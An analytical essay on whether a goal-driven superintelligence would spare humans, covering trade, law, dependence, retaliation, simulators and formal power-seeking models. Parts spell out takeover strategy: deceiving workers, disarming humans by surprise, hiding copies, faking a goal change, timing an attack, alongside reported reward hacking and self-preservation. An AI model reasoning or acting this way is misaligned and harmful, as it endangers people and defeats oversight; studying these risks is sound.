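Economists argue that everyone has something to offer in trade. An agent has a comparative advantage in producing a good if it gives up less of other goods to produce it than its trading partner would. Even an agent that is worse than its partner at producing everything has a comparative advantage in something, except in the unlikely case that it is worse by the same factor for every good.

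Suppose an AI can make 100 parts or 50 designs in an hour, and a human can make 1 part or 1 design. The AI is far better at both. But the AI gives up 2 parts for each design it makes, while the human gives up only 1. The human therefore has the comparative advantage in designs.

The human and the AI could trade at 1.5 parts per design. The human spends an hour on a design and receives 1.5 parts, half a part more than they could have made in that time. The AI gives 1.5 parts for a design that would have taken it as long as making 2 parts, so it also gains half a part. Both still gain however much faster the AI becomes, as long as its speed at both tasks increases by the same factor.

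But the human also needs energy. Suppose that the energy that supports a human for an hour would run the AI for a tenth of an hour. In that time the AI could make 10 parts. Its options then look like this, compared with leaving the human alone:

| What the AI does | Its gain for each hour of human life, in parts |
|---|---|
| Leaves the human alone | 0 |
| Buys a design for 1.5 parts | 0.5 |
| Makes the human produce a design for nothing | 2 |
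| Takes the human's energy and runs itself | 10 |

Replacing the human gains the AI 20 times as much as trading with them. Replacement is better for the AI even than forced labour, because an hour of the human's work is worth only 2 parts to the AI even if it gives the human nothing in return. The AI would prefer trade only if the human's energy could run the AI for less than 18 seconds (0.005 hours).

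The theorem shows only that both sides do better by trading than by leaving each other alone. It assumes that each side keeps its own resources if they don't agree on a price, and this assumption fails for a human facing a sufficiently powerful AI. As one LessWrong commenter pointed out, the theorem doesn't rule out that an agent could do even better by killing its partner and taking their things. To conclude that the AI will trade, one has to compare trade with every other use of the human's resources, as with the creativity argument.

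European colonists traded with Native Americans and still took most of North America. A LessWrong post claimed that there hadn't been much trade, which a reader called "wildly mistaken". The fur and deerskin trades were large, colonists bought big tracts of land, and wampum (shell beads) was at times legal currency in Massachusetts. The post's author replied that the trade was still small compared with the theft.

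A ruler can take a middle course by taxing his subjects. If he expects to tax them for many years, he has a reason to leave them enough to go on producing, which economists call an encompassing interest in their prosperity. He keeps them because he can't make the land yield more without them. In the example, though, the AI could collect at most 2 parts' worth of work an hour in tax, while it would make 10 by using the energy itself.

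### When law or force makes trade safe

People trade safely with much stronger neighbours because the law punishes robbery. The law can protect a human trading with an AI in the same way if the AI expects to lose more from punishment than it gains by taking the human's energy. In the example, the AI gains 9.5 more parts an hour by taking the energy than by trading. If a court catches half of all thefts, it needs a penalty of more than 19 parts for each hour's worth of energy to deter the AI. No penalty is large enough if the AI can always avoid the court or defeat the people who enforce the court's decisions.

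Other AIs might enforce the law as well, since any of them could be the next victim. This would help humans if the AIs couldn't easily protect their own property without protecting everyone's. But they could agree on rules that protected only AIs, and they might gain more from dividing human property among themselves than from protecting it.

Secure property rights would not be enough to protect people who had only their work to sell. The human in the example earns 1.5 parts an hour, but the AI would pay up to 10 parts for the energy that keeps the human alive for that hour. A human who owned that energy could refuse to sell it, but the AI would outbid one who had to buy it, without breaking any law.

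This problem is central to a recent debate about jobs. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) reposted a 2024 essay because, he wrote, most people had misread it as claiming that comparative advantage will definitely give humans good jobs. He had claimed only that it could, for example if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting humans.

Smith gives the example of a doctor's appointment. In an hour, a human doctor produces $200 of value, and an AI using a given amount of computing power produces $1,000. But the same computing power would produce $2,000 if used for electrical engineering, so it makes sense to leave the appointment to the human, even though the AI is five times better at it. Smith argues that making AI cheaper to run doesn't change this, because a richer society finds ever more valuable things for it to do.

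The reasoning works if computing power is what limits AI. In the earlier example, if the AI has plenty of energy but no spare chips, a human's energy would produce no additional parts instead of 10. The AI then does better to buy the design than to take the energy, though it could still gain by forcing the human to work. Smith thinks computing power may be the limit in the real world for some time. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have hardly changed, so something other than energy must be making computing power hard to produce.

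If energy or land is the limiting resource, humans could decline as horses did after cars arrived. Horses could still pull things as well as before, but they needed stables on urban land and people to look after them, and that land and labour had become more valuable for other purposes. The world now has about 40 per cent fewer horses than in 1890, and Europe has 90 per cent fewer. Smith therefore favours laws that stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

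*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to the 2024 version, had already pointed out that if governments have to save people from being outbid, comparative advantage no longer guarantees anything and the argument depends on politics. Smith accepts much of this in the clarification. The reply also mentions practical difficulties, such as the time it takes to explain a job to a person. In the example, the AI gains half a part from each design it buys, so it loses more than it gains if it spends more than 18 seconds explaining what it wants. It would also lose if flaws in the human's design spoiled even a few of its parts. For the same reason, patients might refuse a human surgeon who charged less than an AI but lost more patients.

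Smith assumes throughout that people own the AIs and receive the profits, and he lists as a separate worry that AIs might demand to own themselves. A paperclip maximizer that had escaped human control would be an example of that worry. It would also build its own chip factories, so the shortage that protects human jobs would last only until they were built. It would obey a limit on data centres only while someone could enforce it.

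### Dependence during a transition

A paperclip-making AI that can't yet maintain itself has a much better reason to keep people alive than a small gain from trade. People run the power stations that supply its electricity, make its chips, and supply the chip factories with chemicals, water and spare parts. If it killed everyone, the power would soon fail and it would stop making paperclips. During this period, people are useful to the AI as long as they do this work better than the machines it already has, even if better machines are possible.

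Even a very impatient AI would then wait. At the rate in the previous section, an expanding AI loses 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of everything it could ever reach for each year it delays, or 2 × 10⁻⁹ over ten years. If killing everyone now carried a 10 per cent risk that its industry would collapse before robots could take over, and waiting ten years removed that risk, waiting would obviously be better.

Waiting also has risks. Humans might discover the AI's plans and switch it off, or someone might build a rival. Suppose these dangers come to 0.5 per cent a year. The AI would still accept them over the ten years, since 5 per cent is less than 10 per cent. But it doesn't have to wait for all ten. Suppose its robots improve quickly at first, so that by the seventh year the risk of collapse has fallen to 1 per cent, and another year would reduce it only to 0.7 per cent. That extra year would remove 0.3 percentage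 points of risk and add 0.5, so the AI should stop waiting. Its dependence on people could therefore stop protecting them some time before it can manage perfectly well without them.

People might not notice when the AI stopped depending on them. They could count the robots and automated factories, but they couldn't see how confident the AI was that these were enough to replace human workers. They could try to prolong the dependence by keeping people in jobs essential to the AI's industry. But each company would save money by automating its share of these jobs, and the AI would have a reason to offer companies good machines.

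An AI's dependence on human labor would also protect people, because the AI would need them to run the power grid and bring in the harvest. But it could get them to do this work by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Deception might suit it best, since workers who didn't know what they were helping to build would have no reason to strike over it.

### Threats and promises

Workers who did know could threaten to stop working. They could also cut the AI's power, bomb its data centres or release a rival AI designed to oppose it. A paperclip maximizer would weigh these threats by how many paperclips it stood to lose, though it wouldn't feel fear as a person would. If seizing Earth's resources would raise its eventual output by one part in a million, and retaliation had even a 1 per cent chance of ending its project, it should leave those resources alone.

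The threat works only if humans would find out about an attack and still be able and willing to respond. An AI could try to remove any of these conditions. It might strike everywhere at once so that nobody was left to respond, or make hospitals and food supplies so dependent on it that switching it off would kill millions. People might then hesitate to do so, even if they had committed to it beforehand.

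The power to retaliate can also make people a target, because an AI gains by disarming people who can hurt it. Whether the threat of retaliation makes humans safer depends mainly on whether the AI could disarm them by surprise. The threat deters the AI if it couldn't, but otherwise gives it another reason to attack first. Any protection ends once the AI has enough factories and copies of itself in places that humans can't reach. A hidden copy of its software might be enough for it to survive, but it would still need machinery to make anything.

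While humans can still switch the AI off, both sides might prefer a deal in which humans leave it running and it promises to look after them later. But a paperclip maximizer would break this promise as soon as it no longer feared being switched off, and both sides know it. The AI might solve this problem by changing its own utility function, which was suggested earlier as a way to bargain better. For example, a paperclip maximizer of roughly human intelligence whose programmers are about to turn it off could rewrite its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires. If they then let it continue, it would expect to make more paperclips than if they had switched it off, so the change would serve its original goal.

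Having the AI change its goal to caring about what its programmers want would protect them better than any other reason in this section, because the protection wouldn't end when the AI became powerful. The AI would then want what they wanted for its own sake, and would preserve that goal like any other. But it would make the change only while humans could still switch it off and could tell a real change from a fake one. If they couldn't tell, it would do better to pretend. The programmers would also need to remember to ask for everyone else's safety, since the AI would have agreed to care only about what they wanted. The resulting AI would no longer be a paperclip maximizer, so its coexistence with humans would be little evidence about agents with arbitrary goals.

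### Aliens and simulators

Other powerful beings might care how an AI treats humans, even when humans can no longer help or harm it. A commenter on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* complained that Soares had left out the AI's uncertainty about how such beings would respond. The AI might meet aliens who wanted to buy humans, or who refused to deal with an AI that had killed its makers. It might also be in a simulation whose operators were watching its behavior. Alexey Turchin has written a message to future AIs giving them instrumental reasons not to exterminate humanity.

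The attraction of these arguments is that sparing humans might take so little. Suppose the AI thinks there is one chance in a million that it is in a simulation, and that the operators will reward it with 1 per cent more paperclips if it spares its makers. The expected gain is

0.000001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸

This is again about 22 times Earth's share of the sunlight. An AI that considered only this would leave us the sunlight just in case.

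Soares answers that someone would still have to reward the AI with paperclips, and asks why they would do so for preserving humans in particular. Simulators could care about many other things, such as giant gold obelisks. Some might even reward an AI for destroying its makers, and if the AI considered them as likely as simulators who would reward it for preserving its makers, the two incentives would cancel out. A defender can reply that they aren't equally likely. Anyone who runs simulations probably evolved or had makers who did, and may well sympathize with people in our position. They would have less reason to care about obelisks. This is a reasonable guess, but the calculation requires a number, and nobody knows whether one in a million is too high by a factor of ten or ten billion.

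The AI would also consider what it would get in return. If its utility function counts only paperclips in the outermost world, the operators can't reward it with simulated ones. They would have to make real paperclips in their own world, from matter they could use for something else, which makes generous offers less likely.

Trade with aliens doesn't have that problem, but aliens who only wanted to know or revive us could buy stored scans. Living people would be worth keeping only if the aliens cared what had happened to them and could find out. An AI with sole control of the records might lie about it. Soares adds that any such hope depends on the aliens' compassion, since the AI would only be selling them something. A commenter who agreed with him said that people rely on helpful aliens once they have lost hope of solving the problem themselves.

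The prospect of meeting aliens could give an AI a reason to preserve humans for hundreds of millions of years, until the AI had met aliens or explored everything within reach. The fear of being watched by simulators might end much sooner. Simulators who wanted to know whether an AI would kill its makers could stop watching once it had let them live for a century, and the AI might behave well for only that long. This fear would protect humans permanently only if the AI believed that the test might never end.

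A superintelligence would probably think of all this without reading Turchin's message. The message could make more difference to an AI that was powerful enough to do great harm but hadn't yet considered who else might be watching.

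## What formal models and tests of AI systems show

The arguments about creativity, information and trade all compare what an AI gains by leaving humans alone with what it gains by using their matter and energy for something else. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modeled the general form of this comparison mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. A model makes it easier to see which assumptions are needed for Omohundro's claims about AI drives, which seemed obvious to some readers and preposterous to others.

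### A universe divided into regions

Their model divides the universe into regions, each with a state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region, and that action and the region's present state determine its next state. Some actions require resources and some produce them. The regions affect each other only because the agent can use resources from one region in any other. A resource can be energy or matter, but also a technology, since having it makes new actions possible.

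The agent's utility is a sum with one term for each region:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent follows whichever feasible strategy leads to the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if that region's term stays the same whatever happens there. Suppose humans live in region h and the agent is indifferent to it. One might expect such an agent to ignore us, especially if resources are so abundant that powerful agents would have no need of ours, as one writer had argued.

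The main theorem uses the idea of a "cheap lunch", a series of actions within one region that may need some resources but doesn't use them up, and that produces new ones. Let u be the most utility the agent can get from all the other regions if it takes nothing from h. Let b be a strategy for those other regions that needs resources from h. If a cheap lunch in h can supply them, without tying up anything that b needs elsewhere, and

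U(b) > u

then every optimal strategy takes resources from h. The proof is short. Any strategy that takes nothing from h yields at most u elsewhere. The agent could get more by combining b with the cheap lunch, and since it doesn't care what happens in h, it loses nothing by doing so.

A further theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the human region. If the state of h can change the agent's utility by at most Δ, the same conclusion follows whenever

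U(b) > u + Δ

A slight concern for humans therefore keeps the agent out of their region only if the resources there are worth even less to it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate a cheap lunch with solar panels, which take energy to build but later return it. Their formal definition, however, requires each action to return immediately whatever it used, so panels that take a year to return their energy would not qualify. The theorem could probably be extended to cover them, but as it stands it doesn't apply to most real investments.

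### The Bit Universe

The paper's example is a toy world called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of cells that each contain a 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, and it may give 1s in some regions more weight than 1s in others.

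Suppose the human region contains 1 0 1 1 and another region contains 0 0 0 0. The agent starts with no energy, and each 1 in the other region is worth 1 to it. If it leaves the human region alone, it has to burn two of the 0s in the other region to change the remaining two into 1s, so it gets 2. If it burns all four human cells instead, it can change all four 0s in the other region into 1s and get 4.

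Its best strategy changes as it gives more weight to 1s in the human region:

| Value of each 1 in the human region | What the agent does there | Cells left there | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Burns everything | X X X X | 4 |
| 0.2 | Burns everything | X X X X | 4 |
| 0.9 | Burns the 0 and one of the 1s | two 1s, two Xs | 4.8 |
| 2 | Changes the 0 into a 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 9 |

In the last row, the agent cares more about the human region than about its own, but it still changes the human region. If the people living there liked having a 0 in the second cell, they would lose it. With these numbers, leaving the region untouched is among the best strategies only if a 1 is worth exactly the same in both regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude more generally that an agent either uses a region for resources or rearranges it to suit its own values, which are unlikely to match those of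 the people there.

A paperclip maximizer would value paperclips in every region, so strictly it isn't indifferent to any of them. It resembles an agent that values 1s equally in both regions and finds only 0s in the human one. That agent would end up with two 1s if it left humans alone and four if it used all eight cells.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows only that the agent will take resources from the human region, not that anyone there will die. If ideas count as resources, as technologies do, an AI could satisfy the theorem by keeping people alive and using their inventions, or by buying things from them. In the Bit Universe, the agent destroys what it takes because burning cells is the only way to get energy. To reach their conclusion about humans, Benson-Tilsen and Soares also need the premise that a sufficiently powerful agent can get more by rearranging our region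 than by any arrangement that keeps us. People who disagree about whether an AI would preserve humans for their creativity or for trade disagree about this same premise.

They do give a reason to accept it. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and living things on an average square metre hold another 10⁸ joules, or about ten days' worth of sunlight. Humans already extract a surplus from the biosphere, so they doubt that a superintelligence would find doing so unprofitable. As with the Sun's light, an argument that it would leave Earth alone would have to show that using Earth would consume more resources than it yielded, even with plenty of energy available elsewhere.

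The model makes several other simplifying assumptions. The agent knows exactly what each strategy will lead to, whereas a real one would have to guess. Its utility depends only on the final state, so the time taken to get there doesn't matter. The model also separates the agent from its surroundings, so nothing in the universe is the agent's own body, which makes self-preservation awkward to study. The two authors acknowledge that real algorithms can't maximize expected utility exactly, but argue that a sufficiently powerful system that came close would probably strip the same regions if it could work out how.

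### Why more goals favour more options

The agent in that model has a particular utility function. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) instead examines which actions are best for most goals an agent might have.

In a simplified version of their example, an agent stands at a junction. It can switch itself off permanently, or go through a door into a hall, where it can enter room A or room B and stay there for good. It cares only about where it ends up. Suppose the three possible endings have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, but we don't know which ending has which reward. Of the six ways to assign them, two give the reward of 3 to being switched off, and the other four give it to one of the rooms. Going through the door is therefore best for two thirds of the reward functions. With nine rooms, it would be best for nine tenths.

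Turner and colleagues prove a general theorem about which actions most reward functions favour. Suppose the set of endings that one action can lead to contains a copy of the set that another can lead to. Then, roughly, for any reward function, at least as many ways of shuffling its rewards favour the first action as favour the second. Because being switched off usually leads to a single ending, most reward functions favour avoiding it. They give the example of Pac-Man with the usual rules but an arbitrary scoring system. A player caught by a ghost stays on one "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other endings, so most scoring systems favour staying alive.

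They also define power, as the average amount of reward an agent can get from a position over a range of possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from position s, R(s) is the reward for being there now, and E is the average over reward functions. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer influence that reward, and the fraction keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the agent in the hall has a power of 2/3, because it can choose the better of two rooms. An agent that has been switched off has a power of 1/2.

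Seeking power in this sense isn't always the best policy. In another of their examples, one position leads to three possible endings, and a second leads to two of the same three. The first position has more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but going there is best for only a third of random reward functions. For the rest, the agent can reach its preferred ending without that detour.

These graphs model only the agent, so the theorems concern its options and not the survival of humans. Turner and colleagues expect most goals to favour not breaking a vase straight away, since a broken vase leaves the agent with fewer options. One could similarly argue that the agent shouldn't kill people, because it can't easily bring them back. But people can also reduce its options by switching it off. To find out which effect matters more, one would have to add humans to the graph and specify what they can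 do.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't yet understand formally when seeking power disempowers other agents. They also caution that trained systems are rarely optimal and seldom see everything relevant to their task. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a later work, relaxes the assumption of optimality with a theorem about slightly suboptimal policies.

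### What if the desires are random?

Counting reward functions is one way to represent ignorance about what goals an AI will have. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) tried another in *Instrumental divergence*, which uses decision theory to examine Bostrom's claim that shared subgoals make catastrophe the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. How much Sia likes one outcome is independent of how much she likes any other. She is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, so nobody can predict whether she will gather resources or do something else.

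With more options, the agent becomes somewhat predictable. Suppose it can choose one certain outcome or either of two coin tosses, each of which leads to one of two further outcomes. The value it places on each outcome is drawn at random from a bell curve. The value of a coin toss is the average of two of these random numbers, so it is less often extremely good or extremely bad. As a result, the agent chooses the certain outcome about 37 per cent of the time and each coin toss about 32 per cent, a slight bias towards acts that leave less to chance.

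The agent also tends to leave herself further choices. In a game that offers her one of five prizes each day and ends when she takes one, she has a one in five chance of liking the first prize best, so she waits on the first day with a probability of 80 per cent. She also tends to preserve her desires. In a simple case, keeping them lets her choose between two outcomes, while changing them commits her to a third. If she is equally likely to prefer any of the three outcomes, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

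Gallow doesn't think these biases lead to human extinction. Killing everyone might leave a great deal to chance, because the result would depend on how people fought back. A world without other agents might also give Sia fewer choices. And a bias towards having more choices is not the same as a wish to survive. If Sia can either end the game safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time she survives, she will probably play, because most of the available plans begin with at least one round.

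Gallow's results depend heavily on the assumption that Sia's desires have no pattern. A paperclip maximizer values a million paperclips almost as much as a million and one, but Sia might love the first outcome and hate the second. More steel helps the maximizer however many paperclips it has, whereas Sia has no similar reason to want more of anything in general. Arbital's proposal to count short computer programs as goals would give much more weight to goals with patterns. Gallow and Omohundro may therefore each be right about a different collection of goals, and neither collection need resemble the goals that developers will give to AIs. Gallow doubts that training produces random desires, but sets that doubt aside for the sake of argument.

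Some people answered him that a superintelligence would pursue resources because it would lose little by getting them. He replied that a loss is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says Sia would lose little is assuming something about her desires. This is a fair reply when nobody knows what she wants. But a paperclip maximizer's losses are the paperclips it gives up, which the earlier calculations about sunlight and delay compare directly.

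### From a useful means to a catastrophe

An agent may also decline to pursue something that would help it. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) raises five challenges to the theorems. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) divides instrumental convergence into three claims of increasing strength. The first is that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that agents will probably pursue those things, and the third is that they will pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

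Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Most people want some money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Evidence for the weakest claim is therefore poor evidence for the strongest. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in Philosophical Studies, argues that even the weakest claim faces a difficulty, because one must first explain what it is to promote a goal.

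Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to countries. A state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it places a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI might likewise want power, but not enough to seek our extinction.

These are good reasons not to assume that every capable AI would be a threat, but they don't show that a paperclip maximizer would be safe, because it has no other goals to restrain it. For such an AI, Thorstad's weakest claim leads to his strongest if disempowering humanity produces the most expected paperclips. The country in the comparison, by contrast, places some value on foreigners and may also be unable to destroy its rivals safely.

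Thorstad's objection therefore mainly concerns whether anyone will build such an agent. An AI that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned but not dangerous. A dangerous AI would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so highly that it outweighed that harm. Thorstad accepts that developers will make mistakes in specifying goals, but thinks further argument is needed to show that the mistakes will be that large.

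### Dreamland

Thorstad also objects to how Turner and colleagues count. He replaces the switched-off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each state, it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and there are still two rooms behind the door, the best ending is in Dreamland for ten out of twelve random reward functions. By the same reasoning that led us to expect an agent to avoid being switched off, we should now expect it to go to Dreamland.

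If this works, developers have an easy way to make AIs harmless. If it doesn't, that is probably because a sensible agent would see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another. But then we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states, and that is equally true when there is only one switched-off state.

The problem resembles the one Yudkowsky found in Mijic's proposal, where the result depended on how someone divided actions into kinds. It affects predictions less when we know the agent's goal. We can predict without counting anything that a paperclip maximizer would avoid all ten dream states and being switched off, because it would get no paperclips in either case.

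Thorstad's remaining objection is that shuffling rewards doesn't show how likely an agent is to end up with the resulting values. Neither upbringing nor training assigns values at random. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Shuffling these numbers gives a person who loves robbery, but it doesn't follow that the first person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would make most shuffles criminal without making the person any more likely to commit a crime.

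This is a strong objection to treating "most reward functions" as a probability. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated it, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some functions are more likely than others. They answer that it may still be hard to specify a function that doesn't reward the wrong kind of power-seeking. Whether they are right depends on how training goes wrong in practice, which can't be determined from the theorems.

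### Would it keep its goal?

Goal preservation survives Gallow's test fairly well, unlike the other subgoals, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject it in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue that an agent that abandons its goal doesn't thereby fail to do what the goal requires. A paperclip maker that stops caring about paperclips at noon and makes none in the afternoon isn't neglecting the means to its goal, because it no longer has that goal. On their view, an agent can be good at choosing the means to its goals without being committed to keeping those goals.

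In a discussion of the paper, Southan explains why defenders of instrumental convergence can't reply that it would be wrong, from the paperclip maker's standpoint, to become something that makes no paperclips. An agent that believes some action is morally wrong may have a reason not to turn into an agent that will do it, but the convergence argument is supposed to work without assuming that there are moral truths.

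A better reply concerns how the agent evaluates the future. One objection in the LessWrong discussion of the paper is that AIs may well have preferences of the form

E[Σₜ Vₜ₀(sₜ)]

This is the expected total value of the world's states at all later times t, measured by the values the agent has now, at time t₀. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips can make 100 a day, or change its goal and make 150 stamps a day instead. The change would reduce its daily score from 100 to 0 by its present values, so it refuses. If it scored each day by the values it had that day, and counted a stamp then as it counts a paperclip now, its score would rise to 150 and it would accept.

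The expected paperclip maximizer is by definition the first kind of machine. Southan and his co-authors therefore don't refute Häggström's defence of the maximizer, but they show that the defence requires an agent that is skilled at choosing means and also cares now about what happens after its goal has changed. The same objector thinks developers will probably build AIs like this, because humans are roughly like this and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AIs that aren't.

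### How trained systems behave

Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on what AI systems will want. There is some evidence, from a limited setting, that training can lead agents with different goals to adopt self-preservation as a subgoal. Turner and colleagues note that avoiding death in Atari video games helps both an agent trying to finish the game and one rewarded only for curiosity.

Other experiments suggest that trained agents often don't pursue the goals their designers had in mind. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes. The agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the tomatoes, which earned it a high reward because it couldn't see any dry ones. Similarly, Omohundro's chess robot could score well without winning by changing the register that recorded its wins.

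In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in a place with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. The agent seems to have come to value keys for their own sake, though they had been useful only for opening chests. The result supports Yudkowsky and Soares's concession that training may turn some means into terminal values. It also suggests that an AI trained to rely on people might come to value having them around. But it would value whatever feature of people its training had picked out, which might have little to do with their welfare.

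A third agent, trained where trees were plentiful, learned to cut them down as fast as possible. When researchers moved it elsewhere, it destroyed the forest, even though trees were useful to it. A perfect maximizer wouldn't destroy a source it still needed, but a less competent system might. Arguments from usefulness tend to overlook this risk.

Thorstad stresses that these agents were very simple, and he expects language models to do better. To illustrate this, he used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research, as the AI does in an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The model answered that it would not, and wrote that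 its goal would be to "eradicate suffering and save lives efficiently". When he asked about the game with the chests, it also rejected collecting keys and leaving the chests closed.

The model's answers show that it could recognize what a person giving it such a goal would want. They are much weaker evidence of what a system would do if it had the power to act. Thorstad asked only one model a few questions, and he accepts that an AI with dangerous goals would have reason to hide them. The model also didn't adopt the goal he gave it. It treated the cure for cancer as something people want in order to save lives, but a machine whose only terminal value was the cure would have no reason to consider such other aims. His test is therefore good evidence against the idea that every AI takes instructions literally, but it hardly tests how a maximizer would behave.

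Even a much larger test of instrumental behaviour wouldn't directly test whether an AI would keep humans, because an AI that resists being switched off may still need the people who run its power station, and one that allows it may have no interest in what happens to people afterwards. To test the creativity argument, researchers would have to give a capable system a goal unrelated to human welfare, let it benefit from human ideas, and offer it other ways to use the resources the humans consumed. They could do this in a simulation and might learn whether the system correctly weighs the value of the ideas against those other uses. But they would have to decide in advance how good the simulated people's ideas were and how many resources machines would need to replace them, and the dispute about real humans is mostly about those two quantities.
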